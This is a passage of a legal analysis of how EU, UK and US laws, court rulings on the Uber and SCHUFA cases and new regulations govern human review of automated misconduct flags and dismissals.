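An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Employers would struggle to rely on consent, since few employees feel free to refuse. A company whose HR department could have looked at the case would also find it hard to argue that automation was necessary. Even when the decision is based on contract or consent, the employee can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

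The limits are stricter for sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership. Software that dismissed people partly because of their sick leave would need their explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Most disputes are about the word "solely" in Article 22. If any human involvement were enough, an employer could avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve". European regulators' guidelines are meant to prevent this. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the drivers' cases, reports that the guidelines require human involvement to be more than symbolic and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. According to a passage quoted on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog, a decision isn't solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account.

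In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the individual right in Article 22 with conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The UK has already rewritten its version of the article.

### Four drivers accused of fraud

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers from Britain and Portugal had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The case closest to a disciplinary dismissal concerned four Uber drivers. Uber had messaged each of them that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages contained no details of the alleged fraud.

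BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, describes how Uber said it reached these decisions. Software checked drivers' activity against dozens of rules and flagged possible fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's output. WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that the two had to agree.

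As written, this procedure is stricter than many of those described above. Great Point's reviewers had no comparable duty to look for evidence beyond a trading alert, and a single reviewer can send a warning from Purview. But requiring unanimity would protect drivers only if the reviewers actually looked for evidence beyond the fraud signal.

The drivers lost at first, when the Amsterdam District Court concluded in March 2021 that the deactivations were not fully automated. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of its review. They could not easily have done so, since the reviewers worked in Krakow and nobody had told the drivers what the reviewers looked at.

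### What the court wanted to know about the reviewers

The appeal court reversed this result for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act". The quotation comes from *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) by Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group that had supported the drivers' cases.

Uber described its procedure but gave little evidence about how it worked in practice. The table lists what the court found missing and suggests records that an employer in the same position might produce.

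| What the court found missing | What an employer could produce |
|---|---|
| How the reviewers influenced the decision | Notes on what they checked beyond the flag, and cases in which they rejected it |
| The reviewers' qualifications and level of knowledge | Training records and a written description of their authority |
| Any contact with the three drivers, or a chance for them to respond | The allegation as sent to the employee, and the reply |
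| Examples or numbers of cases in which a conversation preceded the final decision | Counts of people suspended, contacted, cleared and dismissed |

According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court heard that Uber first warned and temporarily blocked some drivers, but the court had no figures on how often the risk team then spoke to them before deciding.

Uber needed evidence of the work done by its staff in Krakow, because it relied on that work to take the decisions outside Article 22. The court did not find that the staff approved every flag without thinking, and they may have studied each case carefully. A log with the reviewer's name and the date, which is most of what FINRA requires for a message that raises no issue, would not have filled any of the gaps in Uber's evidence.

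The seriousness of the consequences was much easier to establish. The drivers had lost their income from the app and could no longer use it to recoup what they had invested in the work. The court added that a fraud allegation could affect their taxi licences and that Uber had warned one driver it might notify the police.

### The driver who had an interview

The court reached a different result on the third driver. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation. Nobody disputed this, and the court considered it enough to make real human involvement plausible. The message to this driver had also explained what conduct led to the deactivation.

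It makes sense to look for an interview, because it gives the reviewer information that the software didn't have. But the court accepted that an interview took place, and that doesn't establish that the interviewer was willing to change their mind. A company could respond to the ruling by having staff read a script to each driver, wait for an answer and deactivate the account anyway. Such an interview would be as symbolic as a click, but a court would find that harder to recognise.

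The third driver's defeat also does not mean that the fraud allegation was true. The court decided only that a person had probably taken part in the decision. By that standard, the dismissal at Andon Market would also count as a human decision, since people at the lab chose when to open the case and pushed for a harsher outcome. Article 22 covers decisions made without a human, so it gives no protection against a biased human decision-maker.

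In March 2021 the District Court classed the penalties Ola deducted from drivers' earnings as automated decisions, according to *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU. The court ruled on Uber's deactivations the same day. Because Uber had described a human review that nobody contested, drivers who lost access to the work altogether had, for a time, less protection under Article 22 than drivers who lost part of their earnings.

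### What Uber had to disclose

The appeal court ordered Uber to tell the three successful drivers about the automated decision-making, including which factors the system used and how much weight each carried overall. The explanation had to be complete enough for the drivers to understand why they had lost their accounts. The court also ordered Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores".

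Both companies argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. The second worry is reasonable, because a dishonest driver who knows that five suspicious detours in a week trigger a flag can stop at four. But the court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could give a partial explanation. Telling drivers that detours counted for more than cancelled trips would help them answer the allegation without revealing the exact threshold.

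Uber maintained that people had made the decisions. It told TaxiPoint, a taxi trade publication, that the rulings concerned only a few drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020. It then failed to comply with the order for two of these drivers. On October 5, 2023, the District Court found that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had supplied more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the profiling or the software's logic. The judge wrote that Uber might be withholding information to protect its business model.

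The total equals 146 days of penalties, during which the drivers still couldn't see the reasoning they had won access to. An explanation is also only a step towards getting the work back. In a separate case in 2021, which Uber did not defend, an Amsterdam court ordered the company to restore drivers' accounts within a week. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court considered the deactivations solely automated and said they should be nullified. Article 22 can therefore lead to reinstatement, but an undefended case is weak evidence of how often it will.

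### The €825 million fine

The most important recent decision on automated dismissal is from a regulator, the Dutch data protection authority. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, and for telling drivers too little about it. The case began when 171 French drivers went to a human rights organisation, which complained to the French regulator.

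The authority found that software temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and deactivated others, sometimes permanently, because of low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, refers to the "complete absence of human intervention". The 2023 judgment considered whether the reviewers' work was meaningful, but in this case the authority found no reviewers.

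Uber disputes this and has appealed. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021.

The part about temporary suspensions matters most for other employers. A company might let software lock an employee out at once and have a person review the case the next morning, assuming that nobody has made a decision until then. The Dutch authority treated the suspension itself as a decision, because drivers who can't work earn nothing. That reasoning may not apply to an office worker on full pay, who loses much less from a night without email. It would apply more strongly to someone whose shifts, and therefore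 wages, depend on an app.

The fine doesn't settle how much human involvement is enough. According to PPC Land, a draft the authority opened for consultation in March 2025 said that human assessors must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted. Requiring them to use it goes further than the guidelines, which refer to authority and competence. Great Point's reviewers apparently had the authority to act on 130 flagged emails but never used it. They erred in the employee's favour, but reviewers who uphold every flag may also have authority they never use.

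### When producing a score is the decision

Eight months after the Amsterdam judgments, the CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* on a defence that vendors of misconduct software also use. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

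The CJEU considered the three conditions in Article 22. First, there must be a decision, which the court held can include calculating a probability about someone. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. On this point, the court relied on the referring German court's finding that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases.

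The court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it, so that the score plays a determining role. A bank employee may still sign the refusal, but the agency has already made the decision that Article 22 regulates.

The court was worried that there would be a gap in people's protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would then never have to explain the score to the person it described. The bank might have to, but it generally couldn't, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

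The CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception, so the ruling did not by itself make SCHUFA's scoring unlawful (National Law Review, *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring*). Later cases have also involved credit. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores, and that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automatic credit checks on potential customers before visiting them.

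### From a credit score to a misconduct flag

Applying the SCHUFA ruling to workplace discipline is an inference, but the reasoning fits some cases well. Suppose a retailer's software scores cashiers for suspected theft. HR has reviewed the last 50 cashiers who scored above 90 and dismissed 48 of them, usually after reading the score and an AI summary but without watching the till footage. The score evaluates the cashiers' behaviour automatically, dismissal is a serious consequence, and a high score nearly always leads to it. A court could reasonably decide that HR draws strongly on the score. Generating the score would then count as the decision, even if HR signed the dismissal letters. The retailer would need one of the three exceptions and, if it relied on contract or consent, would have to give the cashier a real chance to contest the result.

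The 48 dismissals alone wouldn't prove that HR relied on the software. If HR had watched the footage each time and seen the cashier pocket money, the same figure would show only that the software was accurate. The court in SCHUFA didn't have to distinguish relying on a score from agreeing with it, because the German court had already assumed in its question that lenders drew strongly on the score. An employee would have to prove that HR relied on the software, and the evidence is in the employer's files.

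The analogy to credit scoring is weaker when a flag starts an investigation that produces new evidence. A bank that receives a low score can refuse the loan immediately, but an investigator who receives a threat flag may read the thread, interview both people and find that the message was a joke. The flag then determines who is investigated but has little influence on the finding, so the employee could probably not rely on SCHUFA.

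Reviewers are also likely to rely on flags most in minor cases, where the consequence is a template warning that may not be significant enough for Article 22. But warnings accumulate. If a reviewer issues two warnings based on the AI's labels, and the employer later dismisses the employee because of them at a careful hearing, the flags influenced the dismissal more than is apparent from the hearing record. Courts would have to decide whether to examine how the employee got the warnings.

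SCHUFA also differs from a workplace software vendor because it calculated scores for its own business and sold them to many lenders. A vendor such as Microsoft usually processes messages on behalf of the employer, who chooses the policy and often the threshold. The employer is then responsible for both the flag and the dismissal, so an employee knows whom to ask. But the employer may not know why the vendor's model gave one message a high score and another a low one.

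Finally, a test of reliance doesn't measure whether decisions are accurate. In the earlier example of a million messages, the investigators rejected nearly all of the software's flags, so a court would probably not find that they drew strongly on it. Yet most of the cases they upheld concerned innocent messages.

### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit insufficient. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, and another court then needed to know what information the company had to provide.

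According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could make sense of it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help.

An invented disciplinary case shows why that last suggestion is useful. Mira's employer uses software that flags expense claims scoring above 70, and hers scores 74. If the employer tells her only that the score is based on "patterns associated with fraud", she has nothing specific to dispute. If it tells her that two taxi claims for the same journey raised the score, and that it would have been 61 with only one of them, she can check the receipts and find that a colleague entered his claim under her staff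 number.

Such explanations are harder to produce when a language model has labelled a long conversation as harassment. The model can write a plausible reason, but that may not be how it arrived at the label. The employer could instead remove one message at a time, run the model again and see when the flag disappears. The employer would need to use the same version of the model and run each test several times.

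The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that considers information too sensitive to disclose must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't bar access to trade secrets as a general rule. An employer therefore couldn't withhold information just by saying that its vendor keeps the model confidential.

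But employees may get this explanation only if the decision was solely automated. The Amsterdam appeal court read the right to information about a system's logic this narrowly, so the third driver, whose interview counted as human involvement, got no explanation of the software's part. Metikoš thinks the wording allows a broader reading and notes that the Austrian regulator adopted one in 2020. He argues that an algorithm may play a crucial supporting role even when a human makes the final decision, and that the person affected still has an interest in knowing how it worked.

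Under the narrow reading, a company that improves its human review may owe its staff less information about the software. A cashier dismissed by software alone could demand to know which transactions counted against her. If an investigator interviewed her first, she could still ask for a copy of her personal data, but might not learn why the software flagged her. She needs that explanation less after a real review, but she still needs it, because a misleading flag may have led the investigator to spend the whole interview asking about the wrong thing.

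## Laws that reserve the decision for a person

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without a person but doesn't define what the person has to do, so the Amsterdam judges had to work it out from what Uber could and couldn't show about its reviewers. Newer laws are more specific but differ a lot in what they require. An EU directive requires a person to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone who works through an app. The EU's AI Act requires trained people to oversee the software, but not to make each decision. The UK and California let software decide in many cases, but give employees extra rights when no person was properly involved.

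### Suspensions under the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Platform Work Directive* (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Article 10(5) requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that causes them equivalent harm. The rule has no exception for consent or contractual necessity, and it protects self-employed couriers as well as employees.

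Because the rule covers suspensions, a platform can't let software lock a driver out and leave the review for later. Uber and the Dutch regulator are still disputing that practice under the GDPR.

The directive is vaguer about how carefully the person must examine each case. Staff who oversee and evaluate the automated systems need the competence, training and authority to do so, including to override automated decisions. But the text doesn't expressly apply these requirements to whoever decides on a suspension. A platform might argue that it complies even if a junior employee approves 200 suspensions a day, since a human being took each decision. A court could well reject that argument, as the Amsterdam court rejected symbolic review, but it would have to read a standard of careful review into Article 10(5).

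Overseers also get protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. This unusual protection should reduce the fear of blame that can lead reviewers to uphold doubtful flags. It would probably stop a platform from cutting an overseer's bonus for overriding the software too often, but the platform could still choose overseers who rarely override anything.

Under the directive, workers can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took "or supported". The Uber driver who lost his case because of an interview would therefore have been entitled to reasons. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect, and name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks.

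A platform must also correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights within two weeks of the decision, not of the worker's request for review. If a platform suspends a courier on March 1 and she asks for a review on March 10, the reply could arrive as late as March 24, nine days after the deadline for correcting the decision. A cautious platform would therefore check its suspensions without waiting for complaints. The duty to correct may not apply to a suspension that is mistaken but infringes no one's rights.

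Other provisions limit what the software may analyse. Platforms may not use automated systems to process workers' private conversations, including those with colleagues, or data on their emotional state. They also may not try to predict whether workers will organise. A delivery platform would find it very hard to defend Aware's sample rule for finding "disgruntled" employees, which combines talk of pay with negative sentiment.

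Before it flags anyone, the platform must tell workers which main factors the system uses, how much each matters and what the grounds for suspension are. Uber's drivers needed a court order to get much of this information. The platform must also seek workers' views when it assesses the risks to their data. The Met marked that step "Considered and not required".

The EU's Platform Work Directive doesn't cover most office workers. An insurance company that screens its staff's chats falls outside it because the company doesn't organise their work in response to customers' requests through an app. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workers in general, but the request doesn't create any rights.

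### Four countries met the deadline

A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law. Until they do, a courier generally can't enforce it against a private company. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the December 2, 2026 deadline, according to a Hungarian report based on EUobserver's survey of the 27 member states (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive.

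Elsewhere the wait could be long. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. On deadline day the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take governments to court. Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers, but such a fine does not help a courier who lost her account during the delay.

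Unions are worried about the delay and also warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The directive forbids governments to use it as a reason for reducing platform workers' existing protection, though a government could say it had other reasons.

There is some evidence that software suspends many innocent people. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed. These are workers' own accounts from a state with no law reserving the decision for a person, so they can't establish how many of the mistakes a reviewer would have caught beforehand. But they show why it matters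 whether a person reviews the case before or after the suspension.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of employers. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include software intended to make decisions on dismissal or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that the Commission's examples include tools that monitor behaviour or affect termination. The category extends to freelancers and other self-employed people, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

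The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, and a vendor might argue that its product qualifies because it only prepares a case for a human. But the exemption isn't available to systems that profile people. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace* that profiling includes any automated evaluation of someone's work performance, reliability or behaviour, and gives monitoring tools that score behaviour as an example.

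A system that gives each employee a risk score is plainly profiling. Software that searches every message for exposed passwords, regardless of who wrote them, is more likely to qualify for the exemption. Purview's threat classifier falls between the two because it rates individual messages, but the reviewer sees each one beside the sender's earlier matches.

A system may also be high-risk when a person formally decides, if managers systematically rely on its "automated risk flags", according to BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?*, a commentary from a business body. This interpretation resembles the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling, but it comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation. Such guidelines don't bind a court even in final form.

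Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the company that makes a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

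Neither article requires the overseer to look at each flag or decide each case. One well-trained person could oversee a system that sends hundreds of automatic warnings, and the GDPR would still determine whether the software may decide those cases alone. The provisions also don't require that the overseer have enough time, unless a court treats time as part of "support". An overseer with 300 cases a day may be competent, trained and authorised but still lack the time to notice a mistake.

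The Act is stronger on openness. An employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Under Article 86, someone who suffers a serious adverse decision based on the system's output can demand an explanation of the system's role. That right would help the cashier in the earlier example, even if an investigator had interviewed her first.

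Employees will have to wait for most of this. The duties were to begin on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date for Annex III systems, including those used in employment, is December 2, 2027. Article 86 depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so employees probably can't make much use of it before then.

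A ban in force since February 2025 prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons. It would cover software that claims to detect anger in a call-centre worker's voice, but not a model that detects "negative sentiment" in typed messages, because that model doesn't use biometric data.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

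Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on February 5, 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

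A signature alone therefore isn't enough, and the more an outcome depends on a score, the harder it is to call the human's involvement meaningful. Beyond that, the Act doesn't define "meaningful", and it doesn't mention competence, time or authority. Article 22D lets a government minister clarify the term through regulations, which could say that reading an AI summary is not meaningful involvement, or that approval by any trained manager is.

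The bigger change concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In the EU, such a decision is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. In the UK, an employer can usually let software make the decision as long as it gives the employee information about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention.

These safeguards can all come after the dismissal. A person who intervenes then must reverse a decision the company has already announced and perhaps acted on, which is harder than not making it. Under the Acas code, by contrast, the employee should have a chance to answer before being dismissed.

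UK law is stricter if the decision relies even partly on sensitive data such as health or trade union membership. Software may then decide alone only if the employee explicitly consents, or if a contract or law makes the decision necessary and there is also a substantial public interest. An employer whose system counted sick leave as a warning sign would have a strong reason to make sure a person really decided.

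### California's test for human involvement

California's rules describe most precisely what a reviewer has to do. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use such tools have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The regulations apply to larger for-profit companies and cover significant decisions, including suspension, demotion and termination.

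A tool falls under the rules if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the tool's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, analyse it along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

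This test is good in theory. Great Point's reviewers, who cleared 130 misleading emails, might have failed the part about analysis, though they didn't lack authority. An HR assistant who studies each case thoroughly but can't reject a flag without a director's approval would fail the part about authority.

If the human involvement is insufficient, the employer must explain the tool to employees before using it, let them opt out, and tell them on request how it was used in their case. For a dismissal, the employer can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a person who considers what the employee submits and has the authority to overturn the result.

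None of these duties apply if the reviewer passes the test. This gives companies a reason to improve their reviews, which is presumably the purpose, but also to make them sound better than they are. At first, the company decides whether its own reviewer passes.

The agency's earlier draft also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a key factor. That phrase would have applied to many of the systems described so far, since their makers all say a human decides. The agency removed it in 2025 after businesses objected to the cost.

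### Senate Bill 7 and its successor

California's legislature tried a more direct approach with Senate Bill 7, which its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, called the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that relied *primarily* on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to examine the output and gather other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses.

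The duty to gather evidence is the bill's best feature. A reviewer who must collect something the software didn't supply is much more likely to find out about a joke over lunch than one who must only "consider" a file. But the bill applied this duty only to employers that relied primarily on the software, so a manager could have avoided it by saying that the flag was one factor among several. The bill also required other information only if there was any.

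Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He shared the concern about harm to workers, but objected that the bill imposed unfocused notice requirements even on businesses using innocuous tools, and restricted employers' use of the technology too broadly. He also pointed to the privacy agency's new regulations. His objection to the notice requirements has some merit, because they reached well beyond discipline to ordinary software for tasks such as scheduling. But that objection has little bearing on the rule that a person must look into a case before someone loses their job.

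McNerney tried again in 2026 with Senate Bill 947. As introduced, it focused more on discipline and dismissal, and required a person to independently verify the system's output before the employer acted on it. That addresses part of Newsom's complaint, and independent verification is a stricter requirement than "review".

### Colorado, Illinois and laws about notice

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions, including those about employment, so a company can't escape it just by having a person sign off on the decision. After an adverse decision, the person affected can seek human review and reconsideration, but only to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. An employer might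 convince a court that it can't review 10,000 rejected job applications, but it would have a harder time arguing that about a dozen dismissals.

Illinois has one of the few state laws that specifically mention AI in discipline and discharge. The law, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups and requires them to tell employees when they use it for such decisions. It doesn't require a person to make the decision, so it would allow an employer to let a model dismiss people if the employer gave notice and the model didn't discriminate.

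Most other state laws on monitoring deal with steps before that decision. According to Gelman and colleagues, Maine's 2026 law requires employers to tell staff about monitoring and the data it collects, and to disclose this to job applicants at interview. New York requires advance notice of electronic monitoring. Such notice lets employees be more careful but gives them no say in what happens after a flag.

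### A two-minute dismissal under each law

Suppose Leo writes to a colleague, "If that coffee machine breaks again I'm burning the place down." A model flags the message and summarizes it as a threat of arson at the workplace. Grace, an HR officer with the power to dismiss employees, reads the summary for two minutes and fires Leo by email without opening the conversation.

| Law | Does Grace's review suffice? | What Leo could demand | When it applies |
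|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive, if Leo is a courier | Perhaps, since a human took the decision | Written reasons, a contact person, and a reply to a review request within two weeks | Once his country has adopted it |
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably not | A decision with real human involvement, unless an exception applies | Now |
| EU AI Act | It has no test for a single review | An explanation of the system's part in the decision | From December 2, 2027 |
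| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Doubtful | Information, a chance to respond and contest, and human intervention | Now |
| California's privacy regulations | No | An account of how the tool was used, and an appeal to a person or an opt-out | From January 1, 2027 |

The directive has the most direct rule about who decides, and Grace comes closest to satisfying it. If Leo were a courier, his better argument would be that the platform had no right to scan a private chat with a colleague. An office worker in France or Spain would have to base that argument on general privacy law.

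Under the GDPR, Leo's case is strongest if Grace usually dismisses people on the summary alone, as HR does in the cashier example. If she rejects half the flags and was careless only this once, a court might find his case harder. But it could still reasonably ask what she considered when she dismissed him, because the law protects him as an individual.

The UK test leaves similar doubts, and there is less guidance on how to apply it. Grace had authority, but she read only the model's account of the message, so she had no way to notice that the account was wrong. This probably isn't meaningful involvement. Even so, the employer could respond by giving Leo the safeguards, and would not necessarily have broken data protection law by dismissing him. An employment tribunal might judge the lack of a hearing much more harshly.

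The answer is clearest in California. Grace ignored the chat thread, which was relevant, so she didn't analyse the other information as the rules require. From January, the employer would owe Leo its duties under the regulations. If she had spent one more minute reading the chat, seen six colleagues complaining about the coffee machine and still dismissed Leo, the employer could reasonably argue that it owed him nothing under those rules, even though the dismissal would be just as foolish.

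None of the laws sets a minimum time for review. That is sensible, because two minutes is plenty for a message that contains a customer's bank details, while a dispute about bullying might need more than two hours. Grace's problem was that she had no source of information other than the model. A phone call to Leo would have given her one, and only the vetoed Californian bill came close to requiring it.

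### Cost and delay

Employers object that this review is expensive. California's privacy agency estimated that its earlier draft rules on automated decisions would cost businesses $834 million in the first year, and that narrower rules would cost $143 million. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed Senate Bill 7 as a burden on employers of every size. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI in a regulation it presented as a simplification.

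The time human review takes depends heavily on where in the process a law requires it. In the earlier example of a million messages, spending two minutes on every flag takes 336 hours. Spending half an hour on each of the 590 or so upheld cases, with time to read the thread and call the employee, would take 295 hours. The laws described here concern serious decisions, and only some of the 590 cases would end in dismissal, so reviewing those properly would take less time than the hurried sorting the company already does. This reasoning doesn't extend to broad notice duties, which apply to every employee and every tool.

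Delay is the more serious objection for platforms. If a passenger reports at 2 a.m. that a driver is drunk, the driver shouldn't keep taking rides until an office opens. The directive allows a quick suspension, but a person must be available to order it. A large platform can staff a night desk. This could be a real expense for a small one, although a company that offers rides at night arguably needs somebody on duty anyway.

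### Review in name only

Unions make nearly the opposite complaint. California's labour federation sponsored Senate Bill 7, and worker advocates objected when the privacy agency dropped tools that merely facilitate a decision from its rules. They worry that a company can put a person at the end of the process, call the software advisory and escape the law without changing how it dismisses people.

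This is a fair criticism of the Platform Work Directive, which requires only "a human being", and of UK law, which doesn't define "meaningful". It is less fair to California's test, which a reviewer can't pass just by clicking, but an employee may struggle to prove that the reviewer failed it. Leo doesn't know whether Grace opened the thread. The employer knows, or could find out from its logs, but has no reason to tell him if it believes the rules don't apply. Under the directive, at least, a court can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material.

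Colorado's approach reduces employers' incentive to exaggerate the human's role, because it covers tools that influence a decision whether or not a person also takes part. The EU's right to an explanation has the same effect, because it covers decisions that software supported. The employee gets the explanation either way. The drawback is that the law also applies to many careful employers whose reviews were fine.

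Lawmakers could also ask for aggregate evidence about reviews. The directive already requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how decisions made or supported by software affect workers. Workers' representatives take part in the evaluation and receive the results. If an evaluation showed that staff had approved 3,998 of 4,000 proposed suspensions, and that half of the couriers who complained were later reinstated, the representatives would have a strong case that the review existed in name only. The directive doesn't specify that platforms must count approvals and reinstatements, so it would help if national laws, most of which have yet to be written, did.

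## Who is liable when a wrong flag costs someone a job

Grace took two minutes to dismiss Leo over a joke about a coffee machine. The laws on human review might get him an explanation or a second look at his case, but he will usually need employment law to get compensation for losing his job. His chances depend more on where he works and whether anyone had an illegal motive than on how wrong the software's flag was.

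### At-will employment and unfair dismissal

Most US employees work *at will*, which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason that isn't illegal, or for no reason. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause once a probation period is over. Elsewhere, dismissing someone for a violation they didn't commit is not in itself illegal. If a model misread Leo's joke and Grace didn't check, the company was careless, but Leo probably has no claim for the dismissal.

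Leo might have a claim if the real reason for his dismissal was his race, age or another protected characteristic, or if the company was retaliating against him for reporting something like harassment. Federal law also protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union. If Aware's sample rule for disgruntled employees flags someone who wrote to colleagues, "None of us can live on this salary, let's talk to the boss", an employer that dismisses the writer for that message may well break the law. An employee who was flagged accurately can therefore be in a better legal position than Leo, whose flag was wrong and who has no such argument.

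Employees with a union contract are usually in a stronger position, because most such contracts allow dismissal only for just cause. An arbitrator can then ask whether the misconduct happened and whether dismissal was too harsh. But most private-sector workers in the US have no union.

In the UK, Leo could claim unfair dismissal. The employer must show that it dismissed him for a potentially fair reason, such as misconduct. The tribunal then considers whether the employer honestly believed he was guilty, had reasonable grounds for believing it, and had carried out a reasonable investigation. Grace would very likely fail this test because she didn't open the conversation or ask Leo what he meant, which the tribunal could establish without understanding the software.

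Under this test, a mistaken dismissal can still be fair if the employer investigated carefully. If Grace had read the thread, interviewed Leo and two colleagues, and reasonably disbelieved them, the dismissal could be fair even though he was joking. A tribunal can also reduce compensation if a proper investigation would probably have led to dismissal anyway.

Many people can't use this protection. Employees currently need two years' service, which is due to fall to six months in January 2027. Self-employed workers can't claim, and police officers generally can't either, so the protection would be little help to an officer the Met wrongly flagged.

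### A biased report and an unbiased decision-maker

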